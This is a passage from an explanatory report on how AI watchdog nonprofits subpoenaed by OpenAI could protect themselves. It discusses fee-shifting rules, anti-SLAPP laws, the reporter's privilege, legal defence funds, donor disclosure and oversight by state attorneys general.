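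Activists from the group Bash Back! disrupted a service at Mount Hope Church in 2008. The church sued, then subpoenaed Riseup, a small email provider in Seattle, for the identities of seven account holders. A judge quashed the subpoena on First Amendment grounds and ordered the church to pay $28,181.10 in legal costs to Riseup and one of the account holders. The Ninth Circuit reversed the award in *Mount Hope Church v. Bash Back!* (2012). Judge Gould wrote that the "undue burden" that can justify a penalty is the burden of producing the documents, and doesn't include the cost of arguing over whether the First Amendment protects them. A recipient who defeats a subpoena therefore pays its own legal costs, unless the subpoena was oppressive, defective or issued in bad faith.

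Calvin would have had a better case than Riseup. The church's request was narrow and easy to answer, while OpenAI asked Calvin for "all documents" on several broad subjects. Gould cited an earlier case in which the court penalised a party for similar wording and for trying to pressure witnesses. But he also cited one in which a party escaped a penalty because it had negotiated in good faith, and OpenAI could have offered to negotiate as soon as Encode complained to a judge.

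The separate rule that protects nonparties from significant expense is more generous but can be very slow. In *Legal Voice v. Stormans* (2013), a women's rights group had been ordered in October 2008 to answer six of 14 categories of requests, but it didn't win a ruling that the other side had to bear some of the cost until the last day of 2013. The parties were still fighting over money in 2015, according to *Stormans Incorporated et al v. Selecky et al* (2015), from the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington. The Midas Project could not have waited that long. Encode would have recovered nothing under this rule, because no judge ordered it to produce anything.

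California has a stronger rule for subpoenas that seek to identify anonymous online critics. When a litigant in another state's courts serves one on an internet company and the critic gets it quashed, the judge must award the critic legal fees if the litigant has no plausible case, according to FindLaw's *California Code, Code of Civil Procedure*. Techdirt's *How Civil Subpoenas Are Used To Unmask Online Speakers* argues that the rule deters people from casually using subpoenas to harass their critics. The rule wouldn't have covered a federal subpoena for an advocacy group's own files, but legislators could write a similar one for federal courts. To help a group like Encode, the federal rule would have to apply both when a judge rejects a request and when a party abandons one after an objection.

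Gould worried that easy penalties would discourage lawyers from making new arguments in good faith. His concern is reasonable, particularly when a poor litigant needs evidence from a wealthy nonparty. But a $60,000 bill would hardly affect OpenAI, so fee-shifting would have been worth more to the groups as compensation than as a deterrent.

### Why anti-SLAPP laws would have done little

Thirty-eight states and the District of Columbia have anti-SLAPP laws, according to EarthRights' *Even in Divided America, Everyone Agrees on Anti-SLAPP*. Under California's law, a defendant must first show that a claim arises from speech or petitioning. The plaintiff must then show that it will probably win, or the court dismisses the claim and the plaintiff pays the defendant's legal fees.

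But OpenAI made no claim against any of the nonprofits, so a court had nothing to dismiss. Public Citizen's *Tendler v. Doe* describes a failed attempt to apply California's anti-SLAPP law to subpoenas. A New York rabbi had obtained California subpoenas to make Google identify bloggers who wrote about him. He dropped them when the bloggers contested them, and a judge awarded the bloggers their legal fees under the anti-SLAPP law. A state appeals court then ruled that the law doesn't apply to subpoenas for a lawsuit in another state.

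These laws are weaker still in federal court. On 9 October 2025, the Ninth Circuit ruled that a defendant who loses an anti-SLAPP motion can't appeal immediately. Jenner & Block's *An Erie October Surprise* points out that a defendant may now have to go through a whole trial before an appeals court considers the question. Federal courts in the Ninth Circuit still apply California's law, including its provision on legal fees, but several of the circuit's judges want them to stop. The Tenth Circuit, which covers Johnston's home state of Oklahoma, is among those that have refused to apply such laws.

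Congress has never passed a federal version. A Senate bill introduced in March 2026 covers only lawsuits by foreign adversaries and certain other countries, according to FastDemocracy's *S 3983* (2026), so it wouldn't cover a lawsuit by an American AI company.

Anti-SLAPP laws would matter much more if an AI company sued a watchdog for defamation. For a group without insurance, the chance to recover its legal fees might persuade a lawyer to take the case.

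### Can a watchdog claim the reporter's privilege?

The reporter's privilege lets journalists refuse, in some circumstances, to reveal their sources or unpublished material. It addresses Neel Nanda's worry that OpenAI could find out which of its own people had talked to its critics. Congress has not passed a shield law, which would guarantee this protection by statute. But most federal appeals courts, including the Ninth and Tenth Circuits, recognise a limited privilege under the First Amendment, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Reporter's Privilege and Government Employee Confidential Sources* (2026).

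In the Ninth Circuit, a party to a civil case can overcome the journalist's privilege only by showing that the material is unavailable from any other reasonable source, adds something new and is clearly relevant to an important issue. Those conditions apply even to material that isn't confidential. OpenAI would have struggled to meet them, since it had its own governance records and could question Musk about any money he gave its critics.

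It is harder to say whether a watchdog would qualify for the reporter's privilege. Judges in the Ninth Circuit look at what people were doing, not who employed them, and ask whether they intended to publish when they started gathering the information. Boutrous and colleagues list an author of investigative books, a student journalist and a podcast studio among those who qualified. An investor whose only publications attacked companies he was betting against did not qualify. In 2020 a judge also refused the privilege to a journalist who had urged the public to stop supporting the subject of his investigation, because that went "beyond reporting".

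The Midas Project did both kinds of work. It interviewed former employees for the OpenAI Files, which it published, so its interview notes should have had a good claim to protection. Its messages about the open letter would have had a much weaker claim, because the letter was part of a campaign. Encode's emails to legislators about SB 53 were lobbying, so the privilege would hardly have protected them.

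Advocates in other fields have persuaded courts to protect their sources. A magistrate judge in New York let Amnesty International withhold the names of lawyers it had quoted anonymously in a report on prisons, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Judge Says Advocacy Groups May Need a Source Privilege* (2007). In New Jersey, prosecutors argued that a local blogger couldn't be a journalist because she swore, was biased and called herself a watchdog and activist. The judge still quashed most of a grand jury's demand for the names of 16 officials, Law Journal Newsletters (2013) reported, but did so under one of the country's broadest shield laws.

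State shield laws don't always apply in federal court. They can apply when a case is there only because the parties come from different states, but they generally don't when it turns on federal law. Musk's lawsuit mixed federal and state claims, so lawyers could have disputed whether a state shield law applied.

Even a strong shield law may take years to enforce. In March 2021, the pipeline company Energy Transfer subpoenaed Unicorn Riot, a nonprofit news outlet that had covered protests against one of its pipelines. The company was suing Greenpeace over the protests, and it asked the outlet for unpublished recordings, emails and information about donors. The Dissenter's *Minnesota Supreme Court Rules Against DAPL Company's Anti-Press Subpoenas* reports that in 2025 the court upheld the outlet's privilege but sent the case back to decide whether the outlet must still list the documents it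 was withholding. By then, a jury had ordered Greenpeace to pay the company $667 million. Unicorn Riot might not have lasted that long without the American Civil Liberties Union, which represented it.

Whistleblower laws can penalise an employer for retaliating against a source, but they don't keep the source's name out of a subpoena. SB 53's whistleblower protections took effect only in January 2026, too late for anyone who had talked to Encode or The Midas Project in 2025. They mainly cover employees who work on safety risks and report dangers to the authorities or to someone responsible inside the company. An engineer who takes the same concern to a watchdog has much less protection. Extending the law to cover such disclosures would be a natural next step, though companies would object that an employee could then give trade secrets to any organisation that called itself a watchdog.

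### Could a shield hide a competitor's campaign?

All these legal protections face the objection that a competitor could use them. If courts refused all subpoenas to advocacy groups, Meta or Musk could secretly pay a charity to make their arguments. OpenAI could do the same, and it has already hidden its funding of a child-safety coalition.

The objection is a good reason not to give advocacy groups blanket immunity, but a much weaker reason to let a company read their drafts. A court can protect a group's sources, strategy and ordinary donors while still requiring it to say whether a party to the lawsuit has paid it or helped plan its work. If the group's answer looks doubtful, a judge can privately examine its list of large donors. A sponsor could still avoid detection by paying through intermediaries or talking only in person, but OpenAI's much broader subpoenas might have missed those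 arrangements too.

### Insurance, defence funds and free lawyers

Money would have let the recipients respond to the subpoenas without fear of closing, though it wouldn't have stopped OpenAI from sending them. Journalists had the same trouble with insurance as The Midas Project, and some pooled their risk. Reporters Shield started in May 2023 because ordinary media insurance was "prohibitively expensive", one of its representatives told GIJN, a network of investigative journalists. Members pay an annual fee, and the scheme pays their legal costs up to an agreed limit. It has raised a $15 million defence fund, according to the Institute for Nonprofit News' *Reporters Shield*, and sets each fee partly by the size of the outlet, how much it publishes and how often people have sued it.

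The scheme also accepts nonprofits that do investigative reporting, according to the New York City Bar Association's *Vance Center and Partners Launch "Reporters Shield"* (2023). The Midas Project might therefore have qualified, though a group that mainly lobbies, like Encode, probably wouldn't have. The Midas Project would have had to join before August 2025, since no pool can afford to admit members who have already been subpoenaed. It would also have had to check that the cover included nonparty subpoenas as well as lawsuits.

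Several defence funds help people in comparable positions:

- The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Knight Institute to Provide New Legal Support to Researchers Studying Online Platforms* announced free advice for researchers who receive subpoenas over their work on social media. Three large foundations agreed to create a fund for their legal bills, but the announcement did not give its size.
- The Intercept (2025) relaunched its Press Freedom Defense Fund in February of that year. It pays for newsrooms and reporters facing serious legal threats, and helps them find weaknesses before a threat arrives.
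- The Security Research Legal Defense Fund helps people whom companies threaten for reporting security flaws. Google provided the first money in 2023 but did not disclose how much, according to Tech Newsday's *Google-backed initiatives aim to protect security researchers from legal threats* (2023).
- The MacArthur Foundation gave $1 million to a project offering legal advice and representation to nonprofits in Illinois, according to Nonprofit Quarterly's *Legal Defense Funds Protect Nonprofits Under Political Attack by Trump Administration* (2025).

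None of these was designed for AI critics, but a fund for them wouldn't have to be large. A full response by a group like The Midas Project would have cost roughly $20,000 to $60,000, and objecting would have cost much less. If all seven known recipients had responded in full at that cost, the total would have been $140,000 to $420,000, which is less than the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended for Encode alone in 2025.

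A fund big enough to cover the cost of responding to subpoenas would still be far too small to defend a group against several lawsuits at once, as Media Matters had to do. AI companies could follow Google's example and pay for the defence of people who criticise them, but a watchdog that accepted the money would have to explain why it was still independent.

Encode got its help from free lawyers, who may be getting harder to find. Nonprofit Quarterly cites a Reuters investigation in which 14 civil rights groups said that, after President Trump put pressure on law firms, firms had become reluctant to take their cases, were hiding the work or had turned them down. These groups wanted to challenge the government, so an AI watchdog may not have the same difficulty. But it has to avoid firms that work for AI companies, and might do better with retired lawyers and sole practitioners. The nonprofit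 Lawyers for Good Government began organising such lawyers in July 2025, but for constitutional cases.

Funders can also plan for legal trouble in their ordinary grants. The Meyer Foundation doubled a rapid response fund to $1 million a year through 2027, citing its grantees' "unexpected strategic and legal costs". Natalie Roetzel Ossenfort of the Alliance for Justice, an association of advocacy groups, recommends unrestricted grants because grantees can spend them on whatever becomes urgent. Johnston could have spent an unrestricted grant on a lawyer in August, or on a second employee if no subpoena had come. The drawback for funders is that some money sits unspent, which is hard to defend when a watchdog can barely pay its staff.

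### Keeping fewer records

A watchdog can't hand over records it doesn't have. It could delete routine messages on a fixed schedule, store sources' names separately from interview notes, and avoid collecting unnecessary personal details. These practices have to be in place before any dispute, because deleting relevant files after a subpoena arrives can lead to penalties and make an innocent group look guilty.

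Outside companies also hold records. In the Mount Hope case, the church subpoenaed Riseup and other online services about email accounts. The other services supplied the information, but Riseup warned its users, told them they could hire lawyers, and objected. A group that wants to protect its sources should find out how its email provider would respond to a subpoena.

Such habits would have reduced the danger to The Midas Project's confidential sources and to the people who signed its letter. They would have helped Calvin less, because the people he emailed in the legislature had their own copies. Deleting records is also a serious risk for anyone who publishes accusations, because interview notes may be a watchdog's best proof that it was careful if a company sues for defamation.

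Watchdogs that rely on public documents avoid much of this trouble. A subpoena for the evidence behind The Midas Project's SB 53 complaints would have revealed little, because OpenAI had published most of it. But companies rarely publish what they want to hide. The public learned about OpenAI's nondisparagement agreements because a former employee talked about them.

### Should watchdogs publish their funders?

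OpenAI's lawyers and executives complained that they couldn't tell who was paying their critics. A group that publishes a list of its donors every year removes that complaint and lets journalists and officials judge its independence. Refusing to disclose donors also looks bad for watchdogs that demand transparency from AI companies.

The argument against publishing donors' names is that donors to controversial groups have reasons to stay private. Someone who works at an AI company, or hopes to, may not want to be listed as a supporter of its critics. When Energy Transfer subpoenaed Unicorn Riot, Trevor Timm of the Freedom of the Press Foundation singled out the demand for donors' personal information and called the subpoenas "a menacing attempt to intimidate". A voluntary list would give a hostile company the same names without a subpoena. It could also drive away the few individual donors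 who keep a small group going.

Disclosing donors publicly would probably not have prevented many of the subpoenas. The San Francisco Foundation told OpenAI in person that it had no relationship with Musk and was subpoenaed anyway. Musk's gifts to FLI were public, and they gave OpenAI a reason to ask for more information. If Encode had advertised Jaan Tallinn's support, Ann O'Leary might have thought it confirmed her suspicions.

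Watchdogs can answer the most reasonable suspicions about their funding without naming every donor. They could publish gifts above a threshold, say $5,000 or a tenth of annual income, and state whether they take money from AI companies, their executives or their major investors. An outside accountant could check the statement. The Midas Project already had a policy on such money, so a checked statement would have cost it little more than the accountant's fee. Small donors would stay private, and a company that still wanted the full list would have to explain why. Larger donors who need anonymity would lose it, and some would probably stop giving.

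### A promise from the company

An AI developer could promise not to seek its critics' records without specific evidence, such as a payment, a message or a witness, that they are working with its opponent in a lawsuit. If making arguments similar to the opponent's counted as evidence, OpenAI could have said in 2025 that it was already keeping this promise. A developer could also agree to seek the records from its opponent first, exclude legislative work from its requests and pay the recipient's reasonable costs, as Grimmelmann suggested to Field.

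Under such a pledge, OpenAI could still have asked FLI about Musk's donations, but it would have had to leave The Midas Project alone unless it knew more than Jason Kwon disclosed. The pledge would also have made someone senior responsible for checking the outside lawyers' drafts, which would have helped if carelessness was the problem.

A pledge is easy for a developer to make and easy to break when a lawsuit becomes dangerous. The Justice Department's policy on journalists has this weakness, since courts have held that a violation alone is not a reason to quash a subpoena. The department reportedly subpoenaed several journalists in 2025 and 2026 to find their sources, then withdrew the demands after news organisations challenged them, according to the Congressional Research Service. A public promise would still have given Joshua Achiam and other worried employees something definite to hold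 OpenAI to.

### Official monitoring

Governments could also do more of the monitoring themselves. State attorneys general can compel a company to produce documents, which The Midas Project could not do. They also have their own lawyers and don't need liability insurance. In June 2026, a coalition of them asked OpenAI for documents about its activities (Moon 2026, *OpenAI is facing investigation from a group of state attorneys general*). That September, California's attorney general opened an investigation into OpenAI's cybersecurity and soon served the company with a subpoena (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*).

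If official monitoring had been stronger, less would have depended on whether a one-person charity could survive a subpoena. Such monitoring needs public money and staff who understand AI. It is also often secret, so the public may still first hear about a problem from a watchdog, as it did with GPT-5.3-Codex. Officials also change with elections, and some have used their powers against critics, as the Federal Trade Commission did with Media Matters.

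In 2025, two attorneys general were examining OpenAI's restructuring with full legal powers, and they still heard from outside groups that had read the plans closely and disagreed with the company. Officials will probably keep needing that help. They could make it safer for outside groups to provide it by accepting confidential submissions and by asking a company under review to tell them whenever it subpoenas someone who has made one.
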